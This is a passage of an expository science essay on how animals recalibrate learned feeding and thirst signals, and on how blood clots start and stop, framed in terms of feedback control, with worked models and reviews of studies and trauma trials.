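The mouth signal that ends a drink predicts a change in the blood tens of minutes later. Once that change has happened, or failed to happen, the animal can recalibrate the signal by relying on it more or less the next time. The tank's filter could correct its pressure sensor this way because the dead time never varied, so it could always match a result to the right earlier reading. An animal that feels ill at noon may have eaten several foods since dawn, and a food can take minutes or hours to have its effect. The animal therefore has to work out which earlier signal the result belongs to, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem.

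### Drinking without rehydrating

*The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that signals from the mouth reduced the activity of thirst-promoting neurons in rats. These neurons are in the median preoptic nucleus, close to the subfornical organ. The effect gradually weakened with repeated sham drinking, in which the rats tasted water without rehydrating. The dissertation concludes that rats learn to be satisfied by water in the mouth.

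A response can also fade through habituation, in which a repeated stimulus loses its effect whatever follows it. Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, found the same weakening, and used concentrated salt water to show that the learning works in both directions, which habituation alone would not produce. They also found that lasting inhibition of the thirst neurons required water to pass through the mouth, and that licking or swallowing alone was not enough. The inhibition was proportional to the amount drunk and lasted for tens of minutes after drinking stopped. The preprint and the dissertation come from the same university and overlap so closely that they are best counted as one body of evidence.

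Animals with an open fistula drink to excess, and these recordings make it less likely that they do so because the mouth signal wears off within minutes. Learning may explain much of the excess, because an animal that has often drunk through a fistula has had many chances to learn that water in the mouth predicts little. Learning cannot explain any excess the first time an animal drinks with the fistula open.

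### A rule for correcting a prediction

The simplest learning rule moves a prediction part of the way towards each result. Let *w* be the rehydration that an animal expects from a standard drink, with 1 as the normal amount. After each drink,

*w* becomes *w* + *a*(result − *w*)

where *a*, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. This is the correction step of the Kalman filter with a fixed weight. In sham drinking the result is 0, so with *a* = 0.3 each session leaves 70 per cent of the previous prediction. Starting from 1, *w* falls to 0.70, 0.49, 0.34, 0.24 and 0.17, so five sessions reduce the prediction to about 17 per cent of its original value. Five normal drinks would then bring it back to 0.86. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, not an estimate from the rats.

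A high learning rate also makes the prediction follow chance variation. If each result has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, a prediction with *a* = 0.3 varies around the right value with a standard deviation of 0.21. Lowering *a* to 0.05 reduces this to 0.08, but the prediction then takes 35 sham sessions to fall to 17 per cent.

If only half of the drinks rehydrate the animal, *w* stays near 0.5, which is wrong for every drink. No learning rate fixes this, because the animal needs a second signal, such as where it is drinking, to tell the two kinds of drink apart.

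Late results can also cause overshoot. Suppose the animal takes five more drinks before the first one's result arrives. If it compared each result with the prediction it made when it took that drink, it would keep correcting an error it had already corrected. With *a* = 0.3, its prediction would swing more and more widely, like the tank level when the gain is too high. Comparing each result with the current value of *w* avoids this problem, but the animal still has to know which signal the result belongs to.

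### Illness long after a meal

Animals can learn to avoid a new food after a single bout of illness, even when the illness begins hours after the meal. *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (Zimmerman, Bolkan et al., 2025) examines how the brain links the two. Mice were given a sweetened grape drink and, 30 minutes later, an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea-like malaise. Two days later, mice that had never tasted grape before the experiment avoided the drink, while mice that had drunk it on four earlier days still preferred it to water, as if those safe meals had ruled out the familiar flavour as the cause of the illness.

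The team considered three ways in which the brain might link the flavour to the illness. Neurons that respond to the flavour might stay active until the illness begins. The illness might switch those neurons back on. Or it might activate other neurons, which later become part of the memory. To decide between them, the researchers recorded the same neurons during drinking, illness and the later test. These neurons were in the central amygdala, a region involved in learning about danger.

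The new flavour activated 34 per cent of the neurons and water 11 per cent. Almost all of these neurons became less active once drinking ended, so continuous activity could not have linked the flavour to the later malaise. Malaise then reactivated the neurons that had responded to the flavour but had little effect on those that had responded to water. The reactivated neurons that responded most strongly to the malaise signal also responded more strongly to the flavour at the later test, which supports the second possibility.

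CGRP neurons, brainstem cells named after calcitonin gene-related peptide, carry the malaise signal to the amygdala. The researchers manipulated these cells in several ways.

- Stimulating them 30 minutes after the drink, with no lithium chloride, produced an aversion to a new flavour but not to a familiar one.
- Stimulating only their connections to the central amygdala also produced an aversion.
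- Inhibiting those connections during real malaise weakened the learning without abolishing it, so other pathways must contribute.
- In mice without CGRP neurons, malaise no longer favoured the flavour neurons, and learning was impaired.

There is strong evidence that CGRP neurons carry the malaise signal, but weaker evidence that reactivating the flavour neurons causes the learning. Removing the CGRP neurons removes both the malaise signal and the reactivation, so it can't separate their effects. A direct test would block only the flavour neurons while the animal was ill.

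Something must also mark the right neurons during the 30-minute gap. New flavours raised the activity of an enzyme, protein kinase A, in the central amygdala for tens of seconds, while familiar flavours hardly affected it. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the enzyme starts longer-lasting changes that make the cells easier to reactivate. Theorists call such a temporary mark an eligibility trace. The experiments did not establish how specific the mark is. A harder test would be to give a mouse two new flavours before it falls ill, because novelty alone could not identify which one caused the illness.

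### CGRP neurons and the end of a meal

Stimulating CGRP neurons stops mice from eating, and an earlier study found that permanently silencing them made meals larger. Many researchers therefore thought that the neurons also help to end ordinary meals. Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, silenced them with light while mice drank a liquid diet. The mice drank the same amount in the same pattern, whether hungry or well fed. The same mice drank more of a bitter solution with the light on, which shows that the silencing worked.

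Recordings supported the same conclusion. About 23 per cent of the cells responded within seconds of licking, but their activity did not build up over the meal. Infusing a moderate meal into the stomach activated only 10 per cent of cells, not detectably more than the same volume of salt water. Concentrated fat activated 36 per cent, and mice came to like a flavour less when this infusion followed it. The cells seem to respond to gut contents mainly when they are unpleasant. Jarvie and colleagues could not explain why their results differed from those of the earlier study, but they suggest that permanent silencing may cause other circuits to adapt.

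Most of the cells that responded to eating did not respond to illness. Lithium chloride activated 43 per cent of CGRP neurons, and only 4 per cent responded to both it and the liquid diet. The researchers then silenced CGRP neurons while mice drank sucralose, but not during the illness that followed. These mice drank as much sucralose as other mice on the first day, but did not learn to avoid it.

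So a fast signal during eating can matter for later learning without influencing the current meal. It may help mark the amygdala neurons that illness will reactivate, but nobody has tested this. It probably doesn't indicate novelty, since the cells also responded to familiar liquid diets.

### Learning which flavours bring nutrients

Mice also learn to prefer flavours that bring nutrients. In *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, Grove, Hakimi and colleagues gave mice two flavoured drinks. Each lick of one triggered an infusion of glucose into the stomach, and each lick of the other an infusion of water. Over six days, preference for the glucose-paired flavour rose from 35 to 81 per cent. When the team silenced dopamine neurons in the midbrain throughout training, preference rose only from 48 to 53 per cent. The same silencing did not affect learning to avoid a flavour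 paired with illness, so the two kinds of learning rely on at least partly different circuits.

Nutrients in the gut triggered dopamine release in the front part of the basolateral amygdala, mostly on the left side in both mice and people. In mice, the release began about 48 seconds after nutrients entered the stomach. Stimulating this pathway with light 20 seconds after mice drank a calorie-free flavour was enough to make them prefer that flavour. It did not change how much they ate, and the mice would not work to receive the stimulation alone.

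The timing is much less flexible when animals learn about nutrients than when they learn about illness. In pilot experiments, Grove and colleagues found that mice formed no preference when the nutrients came separately from the flavour. Overlap may be enough in nature, because the first nutrients reach the gut during the meal, whereas a poison can take hours to act. Animals also seem to have built-in limits on which signals they can link to nutrients. They can learn to lick a flavoured solution for an infusion of nutrients into the stomach, but not to press a lever for one.

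Learning to eat less of a flavour because it is filling, called conditioned satiety, is different from learning to prefer it, and would be a recalibrated stop signal. Simbayi calls conditioned satiety "rather elusive" and cites a 1979 review that found only two successful demonstrations in rats, both from David Booth's work in the early 1970s. The sham-drinking experiments therefore give clearer evidence of a recalibrated stop signal than most work on flavour preferences. Learning may also have less to correct for food. According to *The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, the mouth's contribution to ending a meal depends on detecting calories rather than sweetness alone, perhaps through a glucose transporter called SGLT1. If so, a sweetener could activate many taste-sensitive brainstem cells and still be a poor substitute for sugar in ending a meal.

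### Learning through a chain of predictions

Another way to bridge a delay is to learn from the next signal instead of waiting for the final result. Richard Sutton described this method, temporal-difference learning, in 1988. Let *V* be the result that a signal predicts. When the next signal arrives, the rule changes the earlier prediction:

*V*(now) becomes *V*(now) + *a*[result + *V*(next) − *V*(now)]

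Here "result" is whatever has arrived between the two signals, and the quantity in square brackets is the prediction error. Most versions also give less weight to later results, but the example below leaves this out.

In thirst, the mouth signal comes first, the gut signal follows a couple of minutes later, according to Scientific American, and the blood changes later still. Suppose the change in the blood counts as a result of 1, both predictions start at 0, and *a* is 0.5. If each drink comes as a surprise, the prediction errors are as follows.

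| Drink | Error when water enters the mouth | Error at the gut signal | Error when the blood changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

On the first drink, only the change in the blood is unpredicted, and it raises the gut signal's prediction to 0.5. On the second, the mouth signal acquires half of that prediction. By the tenth, the mouth signal predicts almost the whole result. The brain only has to remember the mouth signal for the couple of minutes until the gut signal arrives. However, any error in the gut signal's prediction also spreads to the mouth signal, until results from the blood correct first the gut signal and then the mouth signal.

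Sham drinking removes the gut signal, so the chain rule predicts that the mouth signal will lose its effect. The simpler rule predicts the same, so the sham experiments can't distinguish between them. An experiment could do so by letting water trigger the gut signal, then draining the water before it is absorbed. The mouth signal would keep its full strength at first under the chain rule, because the gut signal would still confirm it, but would weaken from the first session under the simpler rule.

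A chain of intermediate signals is a poor explanation for learning from illness. The signals must already predict the result or be trained to do so over repeated trials, but the mice learned to avoid the grape drink after a single pairing with an illness that began half an hour later.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice after a light. Before training, the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the light and barely responded to the juice, and if the juice didn't come, their activity dipped when it was due. The error in the table moves from the result to the signal in the same way, and a missing gut signal after the tenth drink would give an error of −0.98. Later experiments added evidence that dopamine activity causes learning. Rats normally learn little about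 a new cue when another cue already predicts the reward, but they did learn about it when Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated their dopamine neurons as the expected reward arrived.

The body's needs also affect these responses. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) put salt solutions in the mouths of rats, some of them sodium-deprived. Only the deprived rats responded eagerly. A concentrated solution restored their sodium faster, and their eagerness faded within the session. Dopamine release followed a similar pattern, and in the rats that became satisfied it fell sharply just before their behaviour changed. A fixed value for the taste of salt can't produce this, so a model of dopamine has to include how much the animal currently needs the result.

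Dopamine may not signal a prediction error everywhere. In Grove's mice, dopamine in the amygdala stayed high for about nine minutes after an infusion ended, and the researchers describe it as a signal that the gut has detected nutrients. In the simple rule, such a signal would be closer to the result itself than to the difference between the result and the prediction. One test is whether the release shrinks as a flavour becomes a reliable predictor of the nutrients.

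### What limits recalibration

Learning from one illness is useful when poisonings are rare, but it makes errors likely. In the aversion experiments, the mice blamed a harmless grape drink for the effects of an injection. Such a mistake can last, because an animal that avoids the flavour never gets the result that would correct it. A mistaken preference is easier to correct, since the animal keeps eating the food and experiencing its effects.

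Delayed results may also fail to show how much each signal contributes when the signals always occur together. Suppose sweetness and thickness each add to the predicted energy of a drink, and every drink so far has been both sweet and thick. If the total should be 1, contributions of 0.5 from sweetness and 0.5 from thickness predict it as well as 0.9 and 0.1, and no number of such drinks will show which pair is right. But the two pairs give different predictions, 0.5 and 0.1, for a drink that is thick but not sweet.

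People's judgements of fat may have this weakness. In Touch with Science's *Your brain responds when a drink feels fattier than it is* (2026) describes an experiment in which 22 adults tasted seven vanilla drinks and judged whether each contained fat. They reported fat more often when a drink was thick or slippery. Judging by texture worked less well for drinks that didn't match texture to fat the way dairy milkshakes do, such as a fat-free drink with a thickener. The hypothalamus responded most strongly when the texture suggested more fat than the drink contained. The experiment didn't establish how people learned to associate these textures with fat, but years of drinking dairy products would be enough to teach them. Someone who regularly drinks both dairy milkshakes and thickened fat-free drinks would need another cue, such as the label, to recalibrate properly.

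A single animal can't recalibrate a signal if its response to that signal is inherited and fixed. Platelets, for example, can't correct their clotting response after a clot blocks an artery. Only selection can change such a response, and it does so slowly, by favouring individuals whose inherited responses work better. In a simple model, a variant that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring takes about 460 generations to spread from 1 per cent of a population to half of it. If the environment changes faster than that, the inherited signal can remain wrong for a long time.

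Learned signals depend on inherited ones, because the brain needs a way to register whether a result was good or bad. In Grove's mice, the dopamine release in response to sugar depended on SGLT1 in the intestine. Glucose triggered the release, and so did a modified glucose that the body can't use for energy. Fructose had no effect, although it supplies energy. The delayed signal that corrects the taste signal is therefore also a proxy for nutrition, and a mouse can't correct it by eating more meals.

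## How a blood clot starts and stops

Clotting relies on inherited signals, and the margin for error is small. The animal loses blood if a clot forms slowly, and a clot that grows too large blocks the vessel it was repairing. No cell measures how much blood is escaping or how much of the vessel is still open.

A clot that grows too large can severely restrict blood flow. At a fixed pressure, flow through a tube varies with the square of its open cross-section, so losing half the cross-section removes three quarters of the flow. Losing 80 per cent leaves 4 per cent of the flow, the figure that *Activated Monocytes Enhance Platelet-Driven Contraction of Blood Clots via Tissue Factor Expression* gives for a clotted vessel. This relation holds when the narrowing runs the whole length of the vessel. A short clot reduces flow less at first, because the rest of the vessel also resists the flow,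 but cuts it off more abruptly as it grows.

### From a damaged wall to an active platelet

The endothelium, the layer of cells that lines blood vessels, normally separates the blood from the collagen in the vessel wall. When damage breaks this layer in an artery, the response goes roughly as follows.

1. Von Willebrand factor, a long protein in the blood, sticks to the exposed collagen. Platelets catch on it through a receptor called glycoprotein Ib, which slows them down.
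2. A slowed platelet touches the collagen itself. Its GPVI receptor (glycoprotein VI) binds GPO triplets, which are repeats of the amino acids glycine, proline and hydroxyproline.
3. GPVI sets off signals that raise the calcium level inside the platelet. The platelet spreads over the collagen, and another of its receptors changes shape so that it can hold fibrinogen, a blood protein that ties platelets together.
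4. The platelet makes a substance called thromboxane A2 and empties its dense granules, which store ADP. Both substances activate passing platelets that have never touched collagen.

Hill and colleagues use the GPO triplets, the signal that starts clotting, as their main example of a marker. They suggest that such a short sequence works well because it is the same in every wound and a single type of receptor can detect it. Injuries differ in many ways, and each exposes a different share of the several thousand amino acids in a collagen molecule. A platelet would respond late if it had to assess all these differences.

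Clots can start without GPVI. People born without working GPVI usually bleed only mildly, largely because thrombin can activate their platelets instead.

### Thrombin, feedback and a threshold

Production of the enzyme thrombin begins with tissue factor, another substance that blood doesn't normally touch. Tissue factor is a protein on cells around the vessels. When blood reaches it, factor VII in the plasma binds to it, and the pair activates factor X, which turns a little of the inactive prothrombin in the blood into thrombin. That first trace of thrombin activates platelets and also activates factors V, VIII and XI, which greatly speed up thrombin production. Thrombin also cuts fibrinogen into fibrin, which forms a mesh through the clot.

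The platelets and the enzymes increase each other's activity. *An Integrated Engineering Control System Model of Primary and Secondary Hemostasis* (Tsai, Naik and Ogunnaike, 2015) links models of the two systems in three ways. Active platelets provide the surfaces on which the enzymes work and release stored factor V, which promotes thrombin production. Thrombin activates more platelets.

A simple equation shows what this kind of feedback does. Let *x* be the amount of thrombin. Suppose that thrombin disappears in proportion to its amount and that feedback produces it in proportion to the square of its amount, since it acts through more than one helper protein. With suitable units,

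d*x*/d*t* = *x*² − *x*

Below *x* = 1, losses exceed production and the thrombin fades away. Above 1, production wins. If *x* starts at *x*₀, the solution is

*x*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (1/*x*₀ − 1)e^*t*)

where time is in average lifetimes of a thrombin molecule. From a start of 0.9, thrombin has halved to 0.45 after 2.4 lifetimes. From a start of 1.1, it has grown without limit by the same moment. A start of 2 gets there in 0.7 lifetimes. So a small disturbance, such as a few stray molecules of active enzyme, dies out by itself, while a large one produces a full response quickly. Injuries only just above the threshold get the slowest response. Anything that removes thrombin faster, such as a stronger current of blood, raises the threshold in proportion.

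Platelets also have a stricter requirement for one of their strongest responses, turning their outer membrane into a surface for the clotting enzymes. According to *Platelets and Their Role in Hemostasis and Thrombosis*, collagen and thrombin together trigger this response most strongly, which keeps it to places where collagen is exposed or clotting has already begun. Requiring two signals makes a false alarm less likely than relying on either alone, but only if the signals aren't wrong at the same time.

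Nothing in the equation stops the growth. Babushkina, Bessonov and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous Modeling of Arterial Platelet Thrombus Formation Using a Spatial Adsorption Equation*, found that their model of platelet attachment, reduced to one dimension, produces a self-sustaining travelling wave. Real blood would eventually run out of prothrombin and platelets, but much too late to save the vessel, so something else has to confine the clot.

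### The core and the shell

*A systems approach to hemostasis* (Welsh, Stalker and colleagues, 2014) describes a clot as a core of highly activated platelets under a shell of less activated ones. The core lies against the injury, is tightly packed and contains most of the thrombin. In the shell, ADP and thromboxane recruit platelets that hold together only loosely. *Platelet secretion* reports that blocking P2Y12, one of the platelet's ADP receptors, shrinks the shell but not the core.

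A platelet's response therefore depends on its distance from the injury, although it has no means of measuring distance. It responds to the local concentration of thrombin or ADP, which stands in for distance because both substances thin out as they spread. In the simplest case, thrombin diffuses through still fluid with a diffusion coefficient *D* while inhibitors remove it at a rate *k*. Its concentration at a distance *d* from the source is then

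*C*(*d*) = *C*₀ e^(−*d*/*L*), with *L* = √(*D*/*k*)

Platelets respond to thrombin up to a distance of *L* ln(*C*₀/*C*\*), where its concentration falls to their threshold *C*\*. Doubling the thrombin at the source adds only 0.69*L* to this distance, whatever the distance was before. The gradient and the threshold together limit the clot's size and make it fairly insensitive to how much thrombin the injury produces.

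Blood contains several thrombin inhibitors, the best known being antithrombin, but they may be too slow to set a clot's boundary in a small artery. With a diffusion coefficient of 67 square micrometres a second and an inhibition rate of 0.025 per second, *L*, roughly the distance thrombin diffuses before it is inhibited, is about 52 micrometres. The mouse arteriole for which modellers chose these values is 36 micrometres wide. Thrombin can diffuse 15 micrometres in less than two seconds, while the inhibitors take about 40 seconds to remove most of it. Flowing blood carries thrombin away from the clot's surface long before the inhibitors can do this.

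The intact vessel wall beside the wound limits clotting more locally. Healthy endothelium releases prostacyclin and nitric oxide, which inhibit platelets, and carries thrombomodulin and an enzyme that breaks down ADP. Thrombin that binds to thrombomodulin stops making fibrin and instead activates protein C, which destroys the active forms of factors V and VIII. Thrombin that reaches healthy wall therefore helps to shut down its own production. The healthy lining acts as a stop signal, serving as a proxy for the absence of damage.

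Enzymes dissolve the clot later, over hours to days. The main one is plasmin, and its activating protein works far more efficiently when both are attached to fibrin. The fibrin in the clot therefore helps cause the clot's removal, whether or not the wall beneath has healed.

### A simulation of a clot that stops growing

Clots in mouse arterioles often grow quickly, shrink and then settle at a stable size. Bershadsky and Nechipurenko (2026), in *Thrombin activity confinement and dense granule release drive the dynamics of arterial thrombus*, tried to explain this with a three-dimensional simulation of an arteriole in which a laser has damaged the wall without making a hole. They assumed that:

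- the injured patch releases thrombin at a rate that rises over about half a minute and then stays constant;
- thrombin above 0.1 nanomolar activates platelets permanently, while ADP activates them only for as long as it is present;
- platelets release their ADP when thrombin exceeds 0.4 nanomolar, reach their fastest rate at 0.8, and cannot refill their stores;
- a platelet joins the dense core once its ADP store has fallen to about 37 per cent.

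In the simulation, thrombin near the injury causes a burst of ADP, and a large shell of platelets forms around the core within about a minute. The core then stops expanding because thrombin further out is too dilute to make platelets release ADP. Once the core platelets run out of ADP and blood flow washes away what they released, the outermost platelets come loose. The rest of the shell stays because a little thrombin has reached it and permanently activated its platelets. No step in this sequence depends on the state of the wound, and the thrombin supply never falls.

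The simulated clot closely matched a video of a real one, but Bershadsky and Nechipurenko had used the same video to set the amount of thrombin, the speed of its rise and the part of the injury that released it, which weakens the match as evidence for the model. A better test came from mice with Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome, whose platelets cannot release ADP normally. The modellers set the releasable ADP to zero and changed nothing else. The simulated clot became much smaller, as it does in these mice, and so did its core. The core shrank because it no longer had a large shell to shelter thrombin from the blood flow.

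They also simulated a larger injury in a mouse's carotid artery, using a two-dimensional version of the model.

| Thrombin released, in pmol per square metre per second | Highest thrombin at the end, in nanomolar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | no clot |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | a clot almost reaches the opposite wall, then shrinks |
| 2 | 1.52 | the artery is blocked after 249 seconds |
| 3 | 2.25 | the artery is blocked after 182 seconds |
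| 3, with no ADP release | 1.71 | a small clot stays near the injury |

Raising thrombin release by half, from 1 to 1.5, raised thrombin's concentration about thirteenfold, probably because a clot now protected it. A further increase of a third turned a receding clot into one that blocks the artery. The gradient formula suggests that clot size should depend only weakly on the source's strength, but it leaves out the clot's effect on the flow. Once the shell is large enough to protect the thrombin inside it, that protection becomes another positive feedback.

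Removing the inhibitors made almost no difference to the simulated growth, in line with the estimate above. Bershadsky and Nechipurenko limit this conclusion to their own model, which doesn't include protein C. Experiments with the same kind of laser injury have shown that protein C limits clots, presumably by reducing the thrombin supply, which is an input to the model. The model also leaves out clot contraction and the forces that tear pieces off a clot, and it misses the first 30 seconds of growth, when collagen probably contributes more than thrombin. Experimenters can check the model's prediction that, two minutes after the injury, platelets in the core will have lost their ADP, those in the shell will still have theirs, and thrombin will have acted on both.

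### Other ways to stop the growth

In other models, clots stop growing for different reasons. *A numerical study of the effect of thrombus breakdown* compared a model of clotting behind a step in a channel with and without clot breakdown. Without breakdown, the predicted volume rose throughout the simulation, and the clot had tails along the edges. With breakdown, the clot grew fast for about 10 seconds, and the tails did not grow and began to disappear after 55 seconds. In *Mathematical modeling of thrombus formation in idealized models of aortic dissection*, which models a tear inside the wall of the body's largest artery, clots fill the regions of slow flow and stop where fast jets of blood enter.

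The strength of the bonds between platelets also affects whether a clot blocks a vessel. Du and Fogelson (2023), in *A Computational Investigation of Occlusive Arterial Thrombosis*, modelled bonds that form and break as blood pulls on the clot. In the model, a stable blockage formed only for certain combinations of bond formation, bond rupture and platelet activation. *Fibrin Networks Regulate Protein Transport during Thrombus Development* reports that small laser-induced clots in mice stopped growing after several minutes, as their surface changed from mostly platelets to mostly fibrin.

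These explanations are compatible, and a real clot probably stops growing for several reasons. A model that reproduces the right growth curve with one of them does little to rule out the others. Belyaev, Dunster and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling Thrombosis In Silico*, judged the limitations of such models "profound". The new simulation still assumes, rather than calculates, the thrombin supply on which its results depend.

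### Is there feedback from the bleeding?

Hill's group at the University of Reading had left the question more open before calling such feedback unlikely. In *Mistake-making*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2022) wrote that they knew of no feedback from blood loss to clot growth, but also of no study that had tried to rule it out. They suggested changing the blood loss from an artery, while allowing for other known influences, to see whether the clot develops differently. Researchers could also look for molecules that flowing blood releases at a breach. Control might also come from outside the clot, perhaps through the nervous system.

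Because its injury never bled, the laser simulation shows that a clot can stop without such feedback, but it is weaker evidence about wounds that do bleed. To model these, Bershadsky and Nechipurenko simulated a ring-shaped injury around the whole vessel, a simple stand-in for a vessel cut right through, with the same thrombin supply as in the laser simulation. The shell grew inwards from all sides and closed the vessel after 42 seconds. Without ADP release, the vessel was still open after 200 seconds.

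One hypothesis is that the large temporary shell lets the same chemistry produce two results. A shell on one side of an open vessel meets nothing and shrinks when the ADP runs out, while a shell around a cut meets itself and seals the gap. If so, the geometry makes a sensor for bleeding unnecessary. The simulation ended when the vessel closed, so it doesn't show what would have limited the clot afterwards.

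Flow also links the bleeding to the clot. Blood that escapes through a wound brings fresh platelets and carries ADP away, and both effects end when the wound closes. *Side view thrombosis microfluidic device with controllable wall shear rate* describes a device that can vary the pressure driving blood through a clot separately from the flow past it, which is close to the test that the Reading group proposed. Higher pressure reduced clot height by 20 per cent on collagen with tissue factor and by 28 per cent on collagen alone. Faster leakage therefore reduced clot growth, whereas a controller that matches the clot to the bleeding would increase it. The likely reason is that the leak flushes ADP and thromboxane out of the clot.

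A clot responds more usefully when the flow stops. In similar devices, layers of human platelets contracted about five times faster within two minutes of the flow stopping. ADP and thromboxane, which the flow had been diluting, built up between the platelets and triggered the contraction. Blocking the ADP receptors reduced the contraction by nearly three quarters. In a real wound, blood pooled around a closing hole would be still, so the clot would tighten once the leak had slowed. Stillness is therefore a proxy for a sealed wound, but blood is also still in a blocked artery, where a tighter clot is harder to dissolve.

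So a clot can stop growing without a sensor for blood loss, although stopping still depends on the bleeding. It is still unknown whether these effects of flow control clot size in living animals, partly because most experiments have studied clots inside intact channels. Schoeman, Rana and colleagues point out in *A Microfluidic Model of Hemostasis Sensitive to Platelet Function and Coagulation* that few laboratory models let blood escape through a hole in the wall.

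### Clotting as an engineered control system

Chemical engineers at the University of Delaware have described clotting as a control system. In *A Control Engineering Model for Hemostasis Following Blood Vessel Injury*, Welf, Naik and Ogunnaike sort its molecular interactions into sensors, controllers, actuators and the process under control, and judge the system by how well it limits blood loss. In a later paper, *An Engineering Control System Paradigm for Quantitative Understanding of Hemostasis*, Tsai, Naik and Ogunnaike treat the clumping of platelets as the actuator, the part that carries out the action. Receptors such as GPVI are the natural candidates for sensors, and the signalling inside the platelet is the natural candidate for the controller.

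The scheme lets the engineers build and test parts separately, instead of writing one model with more unknown quantities than anyone could measure. It can also mislead, because the sensor in a standard feedback diagram measures the quantity that the controller is meant to regulate. The platelet receptor GPVI detects collagen, and blood loss may double without changing the amount of collagen that a platelet meets. A diagram that connects blood loss directly to a platelet sensor would assume feedback that the Reading group could not find.

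Dividing the system into parts is more clearly useful for disease. In *Biological Control Systems*, Ogunnaike argues that a doctor needs to find out which component has failed, because different failures can look alike. Ogunnaike's example is high blood calcium, which can result from a faulty calcium sensor, an overgrown gland that acts as the controller, or a tumour that makes a substitute for the gland's hormone. Clotting disorders fit this scheme fairly well.

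| Condition | What has gone wrong | Part of the system | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPVI deficiency | platelets lack a working collagen receptor | sensor | mild bleeding |
| Haemophilia A or B | factor VIII or IX is low or missing | amplifier of thrombin | bleeding, often into joints |
| Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome | platelets have little ADP to release | amplifier between platelets | bleeding |
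| Glanzmann thrombasthenia | platelets cannot hold fibrinogen | actuator | bleeding |
| Factor V Leiden | factor V resists protein C | brake | clots in veins |

### A clot where no blood is escaping

A fatty deposit in an artery wall, called a plaque, can rupture and expose collagen and tissue factor. *Harnessing the power of bioprinting for the development of next-generation models* describes how platelets then attach through glycoprotein Ib and GPVI. The resulting clot can block the artery and cause a heart attack or a stroke.

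Hill and colleagues describe a mistaken clot that forms without an injury, but the surface of a ruptured plaque has torn. The signal correctly indicates a break in the lining, but it is a poor proxy for blood loss here because the tear doesn't go through the vessel wall. Requiring both collagen and thrombin gives little protection, since the plaque also supplies the tissue factor that leads to thrombin.

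If the Russian model is right, a clot normally recedes from the middle of an open vessel because its shell meets nothing. In an artery already narrowed by plaque, the shell has less distance to cover before it reaches the opposite wall, so a clot that would not block a healthy artery could block this one.

Harmful clots are difficult to treat because they form through the same mechanisms as useful ones. Cheng, Wei and Leil (2019) conclude that arterial thrombosis arises from the same critical pathways as normal clotting. McFadyen and Jackson (2013), in *Differentiating haemostasis from thrombosis for therapeutic benefit*, also describe the molecular events as broadly similar. Drugs that block P2Y12 prevent many heart attacks by weakening the ADP signal, but they also increase bleeding, as one would expect if the shell helps to seal wounds. In terms of the smoke detector rule, these drugs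 raise the threshold for everyone who takes them. The benefit outweighs the added bleeding risk for someone with diseased arteries, but not for most healthy people. GPVI is an attractive target for new drugs because people without it bleed so little.

### When a doctor controls the clotting

Doctors who manage clotting face the same delays as other controllers. Ogunnaike describes a patient with immune thrombocytopenia, a disease in which the platelet count falls too low. The drug romiplostim stimulates platelet production, but its effect is delayed, and in many patients the count swings between dangerous lows and highs. The Delaware group fitted a model to this patient, whose platelets survived less than half as long as normal, and simulated different dosing rules. A well-designed controller could hold the count steady with weekly injections. With injections every two weeks, the count oscillated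 under every rule they tried, and measurements every two weeks missed much of this.

Severe injury leaves only minutes to act. About a quarter of badly injured patients arrive at hospital with blood that clots poorly, and doctors can treat them with plasma, platelets or fibrinogen. Standard laboratory tests, such as measuring how long plasma takes to clot, often take 45 minutes or more. A patient who loses 100 millilitres a minute loses 4.5 litres in that time, nearly a whole blood volume, so the result reflects blood that the patient has mostly lost.

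Viscoelastic tests are faster, with the first useful readings within about 10 minutes. A machine gently moves a small sample of whole blood and records how stiff it becomes as it clots. The tests also show how strong the clot is and whether it is dissolving. But the sample is in a cup, without flow or a vessel wall, so the test measures the blood's ability to clot and can't show whether the wound has closed.

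Two randomised trials have compared treatment guided by these tests with treatment guided by standard ones. Eduardo Gonzalez and colleagues published the earlier trial in 2016. It included 111 severely injured patients at a trauma centre in Denver. Within 28 days, 11 of the 56 patients in the viscoelastic group (20 per cent) and 20 of the 55 in the standard group (36 per cent) had died. The viscoelastic group also received less plasma and fewer platelets in the first two hours. The difference in deaths was large, but with one more death in the viscoelastic group it would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

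The larger trial, iTACTIC, published in 2021, included 396 patients at several European trauma centres. All received blood products immediately under a standard protocol for major bleeding, and the test results guided what the doctors added. The main outcome was survival to 24 hours without needing 10 or more units of red cells. Sixty-seven per cent of the viscoelastic group and 64 per cent of the standard group achieved this (odds ratio 1.15, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.73). By 28 days, 25 per cent of the viscoelastic group and 28 per cent of the standard group had died (odds ratio 0.84, 0.54 to 1.31).

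Faster information has therefore not clearly improved survival. Across both trials, roughly 24 per cent of patients died with viscoelastic tests and 30 per cent without them, a difference that chance could still explain. The confidence intervals in iTACTIC are also compatible with a worthwhile benefit or some harm. Any benefit might be small partly because the first transfusions in iTACTIC didn't wait for any test, so a faster result could change only the later ones, and only in patients whose clotting was abnormal. A transfusion also can't close a torn artery, which usually needs a surgeon.

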